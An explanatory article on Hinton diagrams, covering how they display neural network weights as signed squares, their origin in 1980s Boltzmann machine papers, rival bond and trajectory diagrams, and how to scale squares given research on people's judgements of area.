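# Hinton diagrams and early pictures of trained neural network weights

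## What is a Hinton diagram, and how is it read?

A Hinton diagram is a picture of the numbers inside a neural network, a computing system in which many simple elements pass signals through adjustable connections. Each number is drawn as a square on a grey background, white if the number is positive and black if it is negative. The area of the square shows the size of the number, regardless of sign. The diagram is named after Geoffrey Hinton, who began using it with Terrence Sejnowski and others around the time of Hinton and Sejnowski's *Learning Semantic Features* (1984) to find out what their networks had learned. It has since become a standard plot. *Hinton diagrams*, a page in the gallery of the widely used Python plotting library Matplotlib, supplies code that draws any two-dimensional array this way.

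### Units, weights and training

A neural network is made of units, each of which takes in numbers from other units or from outside the network and sends out one number, its activity. *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience* (Hinton, 1992) divides this work into two steps. The unit first multiplies each incoming activity by a number that belongs to that connection, called its weight, and adds up the products to get its total input. An input-output function then turns the total input into the unit's activity. In a linear unit, the activity is proportional to the total input. A threshold unit is either on or off, depending on whether the total input passes some level, and a sigmoid unit moves smoothly between the two states.

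Most units also have a bias, a constant that enters the sum whatever the inputs are. For inputs x₁, x₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, … and bias b,

total input = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) treats the bias as a weight on an extra input whose value is always 1. They note that this weight is equivalent to a threshold of the opposite sign. A threshold unit with a bias of −1 turns on only when the weighted sum of its other inputs reaches 1.

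Units usually form layers. The input units hold the raw data, the output units give the answer, and the hidden units lie between them. The task determines what the input and output units should do in each case, but not what the hidden units should do, so their role depends entirely on the weights learned in training.

Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error. A program presents an example to the network and takes the squared difference between the actual and desired outputs as the error. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, making larger changes to the weights to which the error is most sensitive. After many rounds, the weights hold what the network has learned, but because nobody set them by hand, nobody knows in advance what that is. Even a small network can have thousands of weights. Hinton's 1992 example, a network for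 handwritten digits, has 2,304 weights between its 256 input units and nine hidden units, and another 90 between the hidden units and ten output units.

### From a table of numbers to a drawing

The weights between two layers form a table called the weight matrix, with one row for each receiving unit and one column for each sending unit. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network small enough to print in full. It has six input units in a line, each set to 0 or 1, two hidden units, and an output unit that should be on when the input pattern is symmetric about the middle. The weights started as random values between −0.3 and 0.3. After 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible patterns, the weights from the inputs to the hidden units were as follows.

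| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Input 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
| Hidden unit 2 | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 |

Drawn as a Hinton diagram, this table becomes two rows of six squares. The upper row runs white, black, white, black, white, black, and the lower row has the opposite colours. From left to right, the sizes in both rows are large, small, medium, medium, small, large. A large square has about four times the area of a small one, and a medium square about twice. Folding either row at its middle would place each square on one of the same size and the opposite colour.

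That fold is the network's solution to the task. A symmetric pattern switches on both partners of a pair or neither, so their contributions cancel and each hidden unit gets a sum of zero from the inputs. Both hidden units have a negative bias, so they stay off. The output unit has a bias of 6.4, which keeps it on unless a hidden unit turns it off through a weight of −8.8. Because the weights on each side of the middle are in the ratio 1:2:4, each of the eight possible patterns on one side produces a different sum, which only its mirror image on the other side can cancel. Any asymmetric pattern therefore leaves a nonzero sum. The two rows have opposite signs, so this sum is positive for one of the hidden units, which turns on.

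All of this is in the table too, but a reader has to compare digits to find it, while the drawing shows the pairing at a glance. The squares are less precise than the numbers, since nobody can see the difference between 7.2 and 7.1, and the scale determines how small a weight can be before its square vanishes. A drawing of the weight matrix alone also omits the biases. Neural Network Toolbox's *Hinton graph of weight matrix and bias vector*, a manual page for a MATLAB function, describes a version that puts the biases in the same grid beside the weights, with green for positive values and red for negative ones.

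The squares in a Hinton diagram can show the sign of a value more clearly than the coloured cells of a heat map. *Plotting Correlated Data* (Koch, 2026) explains why, using tables of correlations between measurements. Many heat maps use two hues that both darken away from zero, so the sign is lost if the map is printed in black and white or the reader is colour-blind. A single scale from dark to light avoids this, but it gives small positive and small negative values almost the same middle tone. A Hinton diagram uses the middle tone for the background and the two ends of the scale for the marks, so even a tiny white square is easy to tell from a tiny black one.

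### Weights in the layout of the input

The order of the columns in a weight matrix is often arbitrary. When the inputs have a natural arrangement, as the pixels of an image do, it makes more sense to put each weight at the position of its input. *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, a set of course slides by Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, introduces the display in this form for a network that connects pixels directly to ten output units, one per digit. Each output unit has its own map of the image, and a black or white blob at each pixel's position shows the weight from that pixel. The accompanying lecture, *A simple example of learning*, explains that with thousands of weights, nobody could see what was going on if each weight were written on its connection.

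A unit's receptive field is the pattern of weights from the inputs to that unit, arranged in the layout of the inputs. The term can also mean only the region a unit gets its input from, and the book chapter *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) uses it in both senses. A weight image is a drawing of the receptive field, in either squares or grey levels. Weight images can also show weights from inputs other than photographs. In *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, Plaut and Hinton (1987) used artificial sound patterns, with 54 input units for the energy in six frequency bands at nine moments, and drew each hidden unit's weights as squares on a grid of frequency against time.

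There is a geometrical reason why a weight image helps to predict what a unit will respond to. Treat the list of inputs as an arrow x and the list of weights as an arrow w. The weighted sum is then their dot product,

w · x = |w| |x| cos θ,

where |x| is the length of x (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and θ is the angle between the arrows. Suppose the strength of the input, |x|, is fixed. The weights are fixed too, so only the angle can vary, and the sum is largest when the angle is zero, which means that the input is a scaled copy of the weights. Guerzhoy (2016), in *How Neural Networks See (Part 1)*, a lecture at the University of Toronto, puts this in terms of pictures: the sum is larger when the input looks like the weights, with both viewed as images. The argument concerns the total input, so it holds for a sigmoid unit as well as for a linear one, because the activity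 of a sigmoid unit always rises with its total input.

The condition about strength matters because doubling the brightness of a picture doubles its weighted sum, so a bright picture that matches the weights badly can get a higher sum than a faint one that matches them well. Guerzhoy therefore recommends scaling all inputs to the same magnitude, and usually subtracting the mean brightness as well. Subtracting the mean also helps in reading a weight image, because pixels darker than average become negative inputs, and a negative input at a black square raises the total. With inputs of 0 and 1, an input at a black square can lower the total or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it.

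### A worked example

A unit might receive input from a 3 by 3 grid of cells, each 1 when lit and 0 when dark. The weight from the centre cell is +4, the weight from each of the other eight cells is −0.5, and the bias is −1. The weight image is a large white square surrounded by eight small black squares, each with an eighth of the white square's area.

Because area represents magnitude, a reader can estimate the total input by eye, subtracting the black area in the lit cells from the white area in those cells and then adding the bias.

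| Lit cells | White area | Black area | Bias | Total input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre only | 4 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| All nine | 4 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Left and middle columns | 4 | 2.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

A single dot in the centre covers only the white square and gives a total of 3, the highest possible for any arrangement of lit and dark cells. When the whole grid is lit, the eight black squares together have the same area as the white one, so they cancel it and leave only the bias of −1. This happens at any brightness, so uniform light has no effect on this unit. Lighting the left and middle columns covers the white square and five of the eight black ones. A reader would guess that the total is positive but well below the total for the dot, and it is 0.5.

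Guessing by eye is also least safe in that third case. With a bias of −2, the total would have been −0.5 and a threshold unit would have stayed off, but the weight image would look the same.

The dot has a strength of 1, the full grid 3 and the two columns about 2.45. When all three are scaled to a strength of 1 and the bias is left out, their weighted sums are 4, 0 and about 0.61. The best possible pattern at that strength is a scaled copy of the weights, with about 0.94 in the centre and −0.12 in every other cell, which gives a sum of 4.24. The dot comes close to this because the centre weight is by far the largest.

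Training does produce units of this kind. In their chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to tell a block letter T from a block letter C in any position and in four orientations. Each letter consists of five squares. Every hidden unit received input from its own 3 by 3 region, and all hidden units had to share the same weights. In one run, the weights were roughly in the ratio of +2 at the centre to −1 in each surrounding cell. When the foot of a T lies on the centre of a region, only one other square of the letter falls inside it, so the sum is +1. A C that covers the centre also covers at least two surrounding cells, so its sum is at most 0. With a suitable bias, one hidden unit turns on for a T and none for a C.

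In these experiments, the most common result was instead a unit whose nine weights were all −2. The unit has a positive bias, so it is on until some part of a letter falls within its region. The T is less compact than the C, so it turns off 21 of these units while the C turns off 20, and the network used that difference of one to tell the letters apart. The weight image would be a block of nine equal black squares, from which a reader might well wrongly conclude that the unit is always off.

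### Three questions for the reader

Faced with an unfamiliar diagram, a reader can ask which weights are large, which signs go together, and whether the layout shows a shape.

Large squares mark the inputs where a given change moves the total most. In the 3 by 3 example, switching the centre cell shifts the total by 4, as much as switching all the other cells together.

It is useful to compare signs both within a unit and between units. In the symmetry network, squares of equal size and opposite colour showed how the network worked. Whole matrices can also be compared. *Modern GLOM* (2026), which concerns networks that represent objects as parts and wholes, froze one network with random weights, trained a second network that runs in the opposite direction, and set Hinton diagrams of the second network's weights beside those of the first network's inverse. The two sets matched except in one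 layer, where the squares differed in size.

Readers are most tempted to look for shapes in the weights, and the digit network in *A simple example of learning* shows how to interpret them. Its training rule raises the weights from inked pixels to the correct digit and lowers the weights from the same pixels to whichever digit the network chose. After hundreds of examples, the ten maps of weights look like rough templates of the digits. But the map for 9 has no positive weights in its lower half, where every handwritten 9 has a tail, because a 7 has much the same tail. When the network mistakes a 9 for a 7, the rule raises the weights from the tail to the 9 unit, and when it mistakes a 7 for a 9, the rule lowers them again. The weights that help distinguish the two digits are at the top, where a 9 has a loop and a 7 has a bar.

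## Where did the display come from, and what other drawings competed with it?

Hinton and Sejnowski's 1984 Hinton diagram shows a network of 18 units. Inside each unit is a small map of all 18, with a rectangle wherever that unit has a connection. This self-similar display suited their networks, which were small and had two-way connections. Programmers who later built Hinton diagrams into their software mostly preferred a plain grid.

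### A map of the network inside every unit

The 1984 network was a Boltzmann machine, whose units switch on and off at random and are more likely to be on when their total input is higher. Two connected units share a single weight, which acts equally in both directions. During training, a program holds the visible units, which represent the data, at the values of training examples for part of the time and lets the network run freely for the rest. The program raises the weight between two units if they are on together more often with the examples in place than without them, and lowers it if they are on together less often.

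Hinton and Sejnowski's examples were pairs of imaginary objects, one from the set A to H and one from the set S to Z. Nine times out of ten, an object from A to D came with one from S to V, and an object from E to H came with one from W to Z. All eight objects in a set were equally common, and a single object had no feature that showed which half of the set it belonged to. There are 256 ways to pick a subset of eight objects, and the network could learn which of these groupings were useful only from the pairings. It had one visible unit for each object and two hidden units in the centre.

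The weights started at zero. After 5,000 pairs, one hidden unit detected whether the first object was in A to D, and the other detected whether the second object was in W to Z. Those two groups seldom occur together, and training had made the weight between the two hidden units negative, so they inhibited each other.

In the figure, the visible units form two blocks of eight with the hidden units between them, so the whole arrangement has the outline of an H. Each unit is also drawn as a grey H. To find the weight between two units, a reader looks inside one unit's H at the position that the other unit occupies in the whole figure. For example, the top left unit has a white rectangle at the position of the left central unit, because the weight between them is positive. The left central unit has the same rectangle in its top left corner, since every connection is shown twice, once in the H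 of each unit it joins.

No unit connects to itself, so one place in every H is free. Hinton and Sejnowski used it to show the unit's threshold, with black for a positive threshold. A positive threshold makes a unit harder to turn on, so black marks an inhibiting effect here, as it does for the weights.

The right side of the H is empty for units in the left block because the left and right blocks aren't directly connected. Anything the network has learned about which objects go together must therefore depend on connections through the centre.

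Much of the black in the figure shows inhibition between units in the same block, which has little to do with the pairings. Hinton and Sejnowski traced this inhibition to their decision to represent an object by turning on exactly one unit out of eight. Each block has 28 pairs of units, so the two blocks contain 56 of these connections, each drawn twice, for a total of 112 rectangles. The inhibition between the two hidden units, which expresses the regularity the network had to discover, takes up two rectangles.

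### Learning the notation from an XOR network

Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, called the scheme a "recursive notation" because the drawing of each unit repeats the form of the whole. Their example has four visible units in the top row, two hidden units in the middle and four more visible units at the bottom, which makes every box I-shaped. The network had to solve the encoder problem, which meant passing a message between the two visible groups through the hidden units. Each of the ten boxes has ten places, for a total of 100. The 28 connections, each drawn twice, fill 56 places and the biases fill ten. The other 34 are for pairs of units with no connection.

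Ackley and colleagues showed a bias where the earlier figure showed a threshold, and drew positive biases in white. This changed only the wording of the caption, because a positive threshold is equivalent to a negative bias and both are drawn in black.

*Learning symmetry groups with hidden units* (Sejnowski, Kienker and Hinton, 1986) shows a network for XOR both as a graph with labelled links and as a set of L-shaped boxes. XOR ("exclusive or") is the task of turning the output on when exactly one of two inputs is on. The example below uses a small XOR network with made-up weights to show how the graph translates into boxes.

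The network has inputs A and B, a hidden unit H and an output unit O. A labelled graph would show +4 on each link from A and B to O, +12 on each link from A and B to H, and −8 on the link between H and O. O has a bias of −2 and H has a bias of −14. The inputs have no biases, because their values come directly from the data, and they are not linked to each other.

The graph can be turned into boxes by arranging its four units in an L, with O at the top, H below it, A below H, and B to the right of A. Each unit is then drawn as an L with four places, and its weights are filled in.

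| Box | Top place (O) | Middle place (H) | Bottom left (A) | Bottom right (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | −2 (bias) | −8 | +4 | +4 |
| H | −8 | −14 (bias) | +12 | +12 |
| A | +4 | +12 | empty | empty |
| B | +4 | +12 | empty | empty |

Each number in the table becomes a white or black square. The −8 in the middle place of O's box and the −8 in the top place of H's box are the same connection, so a reader who finds different squares there has misread the layout. A square in a unit's own place is always a bias.

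H's box has two large white squares at the bottom, for the inputs, and a slightly larger black one in its own place, for its bias. It takes both inputs to outweigh the bias, so H detects when both are on. O's box has two white squares of equal size, so either input will push the output on. It also has a black square from H that is as large as the two white ones together.

The arithmetic confirms this reading if we ignore the randomness in the units. With one input on, O receives 4 − 2 = 2 and turns on, while H receives at most 12 − 14 = −2 and stays off. With both inputs on, H receives 24 − 14 = 10. Even if O is on and sends −8 back along their shared link, H still receives 2 and turns on. O then receives 8 − 8 − 2 = −2 and turns off.

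The graph makes it easier to see that the inputs reach the output by two routes, one direct and one through H. To see this in the boxes, a reader has to find H's place in O's box, then look up the inputs in H's own box. The boxes make it easier to compare units. A and B have identical boxes, so they play the same part in the network. On the graph, a reader would have to compare the labels link by link to notice this.

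### Who drew the first one, and who named it?

Neither the 1984 caption nor the 1985 one credits anybody with inventing the notation, and Hinton and Sejnowski co-wrote both papers, so authorship doesn't settle who invented it. The display may also be slightly older than the 1984 conference paper, which refers to a May 1984 technical report on Boltzmann machines by Hinton, Sejnowski and Ackley. Derthick (1984), in *Variations on the Boltzmann Machine Learning Algorithm*, a report from the same Carnegie Mellon group, mentions that the May report had already described encoder problems. The encoder drawing that Ackley and colleagues published in 1985 could therefore date back to that report.

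Derthick also thanks David Ackley for writing the group's Boltzmann machine simulator. Because the simulator stored the weights, Ackley was well placed to write a program that drew them, but Derthick doesn't mention a display, so Ackley's part in it is only a guess.

Derthick's report also has a good example of what squares leave out. It gives the weights of a small network as numbers. The network is a chain of four units, with two hidden units between two visible ones, and the visible units are supposed to be both on or both off. In one run, the three links had weights of −18.2, +16.7 and −18.9, and the biases along the chain were 11.4, 1.6, 1.1 and 10.3.

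In a Boltzmann machine, the probability of a pattern depends on the sum of the weights and biases that are active in it. That sum is 11.4 + 10.3 = 21.7 when only the visible units are on, and 1.6 + 1.1 + 16.7 = 19.4 when only the hidden units are on. The first pattern is therefore about e^2.3, or ten, times as likely as the second, whereas the training data had the visible units on only half the time. Raising the middle weight from 16.7 to 19 would make the two patterns equally likely, but on a Hinton diagram that change would make the sides of one square only about 7 percent longer. A reader would easily see that the end links are negative and the middle one positive, which is a correct solution in outline, but would be unlikely to see that the network was far out of balance.

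The drawing had its present name in print by 1989. That year, Wejchert and Tesauro's IBM paper *Neural Network Visualization* used the term "Hinton diagrams" in quotation marks and referred readers to the first volume of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), edited by Rumelhart and McClelland. That volume contains the back-propagation chapter with the T and C network. The quotation marks suggest that researchers already used the name in conversation but that it was still new in print. A few months later, Dobbins (1990) used it as an ordinary term in *Neural Network PC Tools*, a user's guide dated January 2, and described a program called HINTON.EXE.

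### From boxes to grids

HINTON.EXE was shareware for DOS computers. A user typed the name of a weight file and the number of units in each of three layers, and the program drew one window for the hidden layer and one for the output layer. Positive weights were white, and negative weights were blue in the hidden layer and red in the output layer. The file had to contain the biases, but the program did not draw them. Dobbins's demonstration network, trained on features of spikes in recordings of brain activity, had nine inputs, four hidden units and two outputs, so the program drew 44 of the 50 numbers in its file.

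The simulator SNNS used Hinton diagrams to display weights on black-and-white screens. Researchers at the University of Stuttgart had been developing it since 1989, according to the university's *Introduction to SNNS*. *Weight Display*, a page of the 1995 SNNS manual, describes a grid with the sending units along the top and the receiving units down the sides. A filled square means a positive weight and an empty frame a negative one, so anybody used to white for positive could easily confuse the two. On colour screens, SNNS instead used squares of a fixed size, coloured from bright red for large negative weights through white to bright green for large positive ones. Both versions were imprecise, but clicking on a square showed the exact number.

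The MATLAB toolbox still used squares of varying size, even on colour screens. *Hinton graph of weight matrix*, the help page for its function hintonw, describes green and red squares drawn in relief, so that positive ones seem to stand out from the page and negative ones seem to sink into it. Nabney's *hinton* describes a function that plots a weight matrix in Netlab, another set of MATLAB programs. Nabney's *mlphint* describes a companion function that opens one window for the weights and biases of the first layer and another for those of the second. By 1994 the diagram had its own article, *Hinton diagrams* by Bremner, Gotts and Denham.

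These programs draw a matrix instead of drawing the whole network inside every unit, and the reason is fairly clear. A map of the whole network in every unit is reasonably full for a Boltzmann machine, where almost any two units may be connected, but it would be mostly empty for a layered network, where most pairs of units have no connection. Hinton's digit network from 1992 has 275 units, so this kind of display would need 275 × 275 = 75,625 places. Its 2,394 weights, each drawn twice, and its 19 biases would fill about 6 percent of them. Two plain grids hold the same weights with no empty places or duplicates.

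The self-similar display, though, shows all of a unit's incoming and outgoing connections in one box. With one grid per layer, a hidden unit's incoming weights are a row in one picture and its outgoing weights are a column in another.

### Drawing the network itself

Wejchert and Tesauro objected that the data in Hinton diagrams "may only be indirectly related to the network structure" and that the diagrams showed change during training poorly. They proposed a drawing of their own to address each complaint.

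The bond diagram starts from an ordinary sketch of the network, with a circle for each unit. The circle's area shows the unit's threshold. Triangles or lines extend from each circle towards the units it connects to, and their length shows the size of the weight or, if the user prefers, how fast the weight is changing. Positive weights are red and negative weights are blue. The printed version had no colour, so it marked negative weights with diagonal lines.

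The complaint about structure is fair for a plain grid but a little unfair to the self-similar display. In the 1984 and 1985 figures, the boxes are arranged like the units they represent, and the position of each square within a box identifies the unit at the other end of the connection. But a reader can't easily trace a signal from an input through a hidden unit to the output, as they can on a bond diagram.

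The trajectory diagram deals with change. It turns all the weights of a unit into one point on a flat surface, and as the weights change during training, the point leaves a trail. Each weight gets an arrow direction of its own, like the spokes of a wheel, and the position of the point is the sum

position = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where u₁, u₂, … are arrows of length 1 along the spokes. The colour of the point shows the network's error at that moment.

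The plot has only two dimensions, so with more than two weights, many different sets of weights end up at the same point. Wejchert and Tesauro acknowledged this but argued that the trails are still useful for comparing runs and spotting the ones that go astray. How much information is lost depends on the task. If the spokes are evenly spaced, equal weights cancel out, so a unit with six weights of 10 appears at the centre of the wheel, as does a unit whose weights are all zero.

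This matters for one of their own examples, the majority task, in which the output should be on when more than half of the inputs are on. The task needs no hidden units. Training turned small random weights into almost uniform positive ones, with a large threshold. With six inputs of equal weight, for example, the threshold must lie between three and four times that weight. The bond diagram shows this solution clearly, as nearly equal triangles around a big disc. On a trajectory diagram with evenly spaced spokes, however, the point would finish near where it started.

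For the symmetry task, Wejchert and Tesauro used the same arrangement of units as Rumelhart and colleagues had. They first gave the network an easier version, in which every pattern was either symmetric or antisymmetric, with each input the opposite of its mirror image. One pair of inputs is enough to tell these two kinds of pattern apart, and the network used only one. On the full task, the bond diagram showed the same basic pattern repeated at different strengths. The outer pair of inputs had the strongest weights, and the remaining pairs had progressively weaker ones. The order of the pairs depended on the random starting weights.

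A Hinton diagram of the finished network would also have shown this ranking. The more original findings came from watching the weights move. The weights into the hidden units acquired their signs early in training, and later stages mostly adjusted their relative sizes. In runs that succeeded, the trails of the two hidden units either matched or went in opposite directions. The two opposite rows of weights that Rumelhart and colleagues printed fit the second case. In runs that failed, one hidden unit usually followed a normal path, while the other, whose weights had the wrong signs, took a different path early on and never recovered. Wejchert and Tesauro suggested that starting the weights in the right directions might help.

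Ackley and colleagues had also shown a network changing, with Hinton diagrams of one encoder after 4, 60 and 120 rounds of training. Three diagrams are enough to show that the network passes through stages, but they would probably not have shown the moment a run went wrong unless somebody already knew when to look.

### What the survey made of them

Craven and Shavlik (1992), in *Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*, surveyed the drawings then available. *Preliminary Research*, a student project report from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, reproduces and compares a Hinton diagram and a bond diagram from an earlier version of the survey. The Hinton diagram is a layered version of the 1984 boxes, drawn for a network with two inputs, two hidden units and an output. Each unit has a box with three levels, which show its weights from the inputs, to or from the hidden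 units, and to the output.

The WPI report praises this layout for describing each unit compactly but says it makes it hard to see how the units work together. It adds that people judge areas less accurately than lengths, which favours the bond diagram's triangles.

The bond diagram has a similar weakness, because it shows a bias as the area of a circle and a weight as the length of a triangle, which are hard to compare. The majority network's solution depends entirely on how the threshold compares with the weights. A reader can see that the circle is large, but not whether the threshold takes exactly four inputs to reach. The older display draws the bias as a square on the same scale as the weights, so a reader can make at least a rough estimate. SNNS's coloured grid and the plain Hinton grids without biases don't allow this.

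Neither drawing shows the units' activity. A reader sees how strongly two units are connected but has to work out what they do with a given input. The WPI report calls this a serious gap, because it is hard to tell why a network gets a case wrong without following that case through. Its author prefers EasyNN among the programs reviewed from around 2000. EasyNN draws links in varying thickness and puts small bar charts of input, activity, bias and error inside each unit. Others were worse than the drawings of the 1980s. Neural Planner, for example, showed which units were connected but not how strongly.

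In their own research, Craven and Shavlik used knowledge-based networks, in which a set of roughly correct rules determines the connections and starting weights before training. They found these networks easier to interpret than ordinary ones because they could read the pictures alongside the rules. This helps with any of the drawings, but only if somebody already has the rules, and the hidden units in Hinton and Sejnowski's network were interesting precisely because nobody had given them any.

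Size was the harder limit for drawings with links. The IBM workstation that Wejchert and Tesauro used could draw only very small networks in real time, typically those with up to 30 weights. The symmetry network has 14 weights and three thresholds. For larger networks they moved to a more powerful graphics machine, and they were still looking for methods that could handle tens of thousands of weights. Faster computers solved the speed problem, but link drawings of large networks were still cluttered. The WPI author tried link drawings of fully connected networks with 15, 30 and 60 units and found that the method scaled badly. Sixty units make 1,770 pairs, and the lines between them have to cross. A grid of squares avoids this problem, so the input weights of Hinton's digit network fit into nine maps of 16 by 16 squares.

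## How should the squares be sized, scaled and arranged?

To draw a Hinton diagram, a program first chooses a maximum weight M, the size of weight whose square will exactly fill a cell of the grid. It then gives each weight w a square with

side = √(|w| / M),

measured in cell widths, so that the square covers |w| / M of the cell's area. It colours the square by the sign of w and centres it in its cell on a mid-grey ground. A weight of zero leaves the cell empty.

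If M = 4, weights of 4, −2, 1 and −0.25 give squares with sides of 1, 0.71, 0.50 and 0.25 cell widths. It is easy to forget the square root and make the side, rather than the area, proportional to the weight.

| Weight | Correct side | Correct area | Side without the root | Area without the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
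| −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.004 |

The largest of these weights is 16 times the size of the smallest. If the side of each square is proportional to the square root of the weight's size, the largest square has 16 times the area of the smallest. Leaving out the square root raises that ratio to 256, so a few connections seem to dominate the network. This mistake also makes it hard to estimate total input by eye, as for the 3 by 3 unit, because areas add up like weights only if they are proportional to weights.

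### Choosing the maximum

The obvious choice for M is the size of the largest weight in the matrix, which is the default in the MATLAB function from Neural Network Toolbox. One extreme weight then shrinks all the other squares. If the matrix also had a weight of 16, M would rise from 4 to 16 and the sides of the four squares above would halve, to 0.50, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.125. In cells 20 pixels wide, the smallest square would shrink from 5 pixels across to 2.5, which is still visible because the side depends on the square root of the weight. An outlier of 400 would reduce the same square to half a pixel.

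The alternative is to set M by hand and cap each square at the size of its cell. The code in SciPy Cookbook's *Hinton diagrams with matplotlib* applies this cap, so setting M to 4 restores the original four squares to full size. The outlier then looks the same as the weight of 4 because both fill their cells, so the caption has to define a full cell as "4 or more".

If the user doesn't choose M, the same code sets it to the largest weight rounded up to a power of two. A largest weight of 4 gives M = 4, but 4.1 gives M = 8, and its square then covers only 51 percent of the cell. Warde-Farley, who wrote the code, modelled it on MATLAB code supplied by Hinton, so the rounding may be Hinton's idea. It probably makes drawings from successive stages of training easier to compare, because M stays the same until the largest weight passes the next power of two. M then doubles, and every square loses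 half its area although the weights have hardly changed.

An automatic M can hide most of the change in the weights over a training run. The symmetry network's weights started between −0.3 and 0.3 and ended as large as 14.2. If the largest weight was 0.3 at the start, the rule gives M = 0.5 for the first drawing and M = 16 for the last. The largest square covers 60 percent of its cell at the start and 89 percent at the end, so the two drawings look about equally bold, although the largest weight has grown almost fiftyfold. With M fixed at 16, the squares for the starting weights would be at most a seventh of a cell wide.

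Matplotlib's example adopted the rounding, but early versions did not use the result. A copy in the source archive of Debian, a version of Linux, computes M and then sets each side to √|w| without dividing by it. A weight of 4 therefore gets a white square two cells wide. A weight of −2 in the next cell gets a square 1.41 cells wide, which covers a quarter of the white one. The fault did not show in the demonstration because its 400 random weights all lay between −0.5 and 0.5, so their squares stayed inside their cells, at about half the intended area. The fault was still there in version 1.4.3 of Matplotlib's *specialty_plots example code*, but Matplotlib had added the division by version 2.0.2.

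### One scale or several?

A program can use the same M for every unit or give each unit its own. Suppose one hidden unit has weights of 8, −4 and 2 from its three inputs and another has weights of 0.08, −0.04 and 0.02. Their drawings are identical if each unit has its own scale, but a common scale makes the second unit's squares a tenth as wide as the first's. Hinton warns that separate scales can be very misleading when a display shows the receptive fields of many hidden units.

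The R package gghinton (Foster, 2026), which draws Hinton diagrams, makes this mistake easy. Its manual lists two settings for the scaling option, "panel" and then "global", and R functions conventionally use the first as the default. Somebody who draws one panel per hidden unit and leaves the option alone probably gets the display that Hinton warns against.

Separate scales are useful when a unit's weights are small. On a common scale, those weights may appear only as specks, and they have to be enlarged to show whether they form a shape. Printing each unit's M beside its panel removes most of the risk of misreading the separate scales.

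### How well do people judge squares?

Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, ranked the ways a graph can show a quantity by how accurately they expected people to read them. Position along a common scale came first, and position along separate but identical scales second. Length, direction and angle tied for third. Area was fourth, volume and curvature were fifth, and shading and colour saturation were last.

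Cleveland and McGill's ranking was a hypothesis, and their experiments tested only the upper part of it. In one, 55 people compared the heights of bars and the lengths of segments within bars. In the other, 54 people judged bar charts and pie charts. Cleveland and McGill excluded people who hadn't followed the instructions, which left 51 in each experiment. Average errors were 40 to 250 percent larger for lengths than for positions, and about twice as large for angles as for positions. Nobody judged areas or shades, so the experiments don't show whether squares work better than heat maps.

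Cleveland and McGill tested area in a later study, *An experiment in graphical perception*. They showed 127 people a standard shape with three smaller ones and asked what percentage of the standard each one was. Each person made 210 judgements, 60 of them about the areas of circles and irregular blobs. People judged area less accurately than position, length, angle or slope. Their errors on the circles and blobs grew as the session went on, presumably because these were the hardest. The measure of error for areas also rose by about 2.6 percentage points when a shape was 195 millimetres from the standard instead of 65 or 130, but distance had little effect on the other judgements.

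Part of the trouble with area is a consistent bias. The psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed that perceived size follows a power law,

perceived size = k × (actual size)^α,

where k is a constant. For length, the exponent α is about 1, so a line that is twice as long looks twice as long. For the area of a square, the table of Stevens's measurements in RIT's *Stevens' Power Law* has an exponent of 0.7. A square with four times the area of another would then look only 4^0.7, or 2.6, times as large.

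Other experiments found a weaker bias. In *The influence of surface complexity on judgments of area*, Verrillo and Graeff asked six students to assign numbers to square cards ranging from 16 to 256 square inches, and found an exponent of about 0.90. With that exponent, an area ratio of 4 to 1 looks like about 3.5 to 1. They cite exponents of 0.86 and 0.92 for squares from earlier work, and attribute the differences to instructions and conditions. The students judged one large card at a time, whereas a Hinton diagram has hundreds of small squares side by side, so none of these exponents applies exactly to it.

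A program could cancel the bias by exaggerating the differences in area. For an exponent of 0.7, it would calculate each square's width by raising |w| / M to the power 0.71 instead of taking the square root. Cleveland and McGill advised against such corrections, partly because the exponent varies from person to person. Mapmakers had tried the same correction on circles representing quantities such as city populations, and by the mid-1980s many doubted that it was useful. In a Hinton diagram it would also make small weights harder to see, since a weight of one sixteenth of the maximum would get a square 0.14 of a cell wide instead of 0.25. Without the correction, readers can still see the order of the weights, because a larger square still looks larger, although not by enough.

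All this counts against the claim in gghinton's *Why Hinton Diagrams?* that area comparisons are "well-calibrated in human vision". Foster says a heat map can't show whether 0.35 is more than twice 0.16. The true ratio is 2.19, but the larger square would look 1.7 times as large with an exponent of 0.7 and about twice as large with 0.9, so a reader of squares could easily get it wrong too. Foster also writes that areas are easy to compare across the matrix, whereas Cleveland and McGill found that distance affects area judgements more than any other kind. Foster cites their 1984 ranking, but the list in gghinton reverses their order by placing area above angle.

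People may well read area better than shading. Cleveland and McGill expected this in 1984, but neither of their studies tested it.

### Black, white and grey

The colour of a square might also change its apparent size. A white shape on a black background often looks larger than a black shape of the same size on a white background. According to Scientific American, Galileo puzzled over this effect, and Hermann von Helmholtz later named it the irradiation illusion. If it carried over to Hinton diagrams, readers would overestimate the magnitude of positive weights and underestimate that of negative ones.

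The mid-grey ground probably prevents most of this. For *Neuronal nonlinearity explains greater visual spatial resolution for darks than lights*, Kremkow, Jin and colleagues (2014) measured how large an area of the visual field individual nerve cells responded to in anaesthetized cats. In the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes to the cortex, the areas were 1.47 times as large for light patches on a dark ground as for dark patches on a light one. On a grey ground the ratio was 0.99. In the visual cortex, the ratio fell from 1.29 to 0.8 on the grey ground, where the areas were slightly larger for dark patches.

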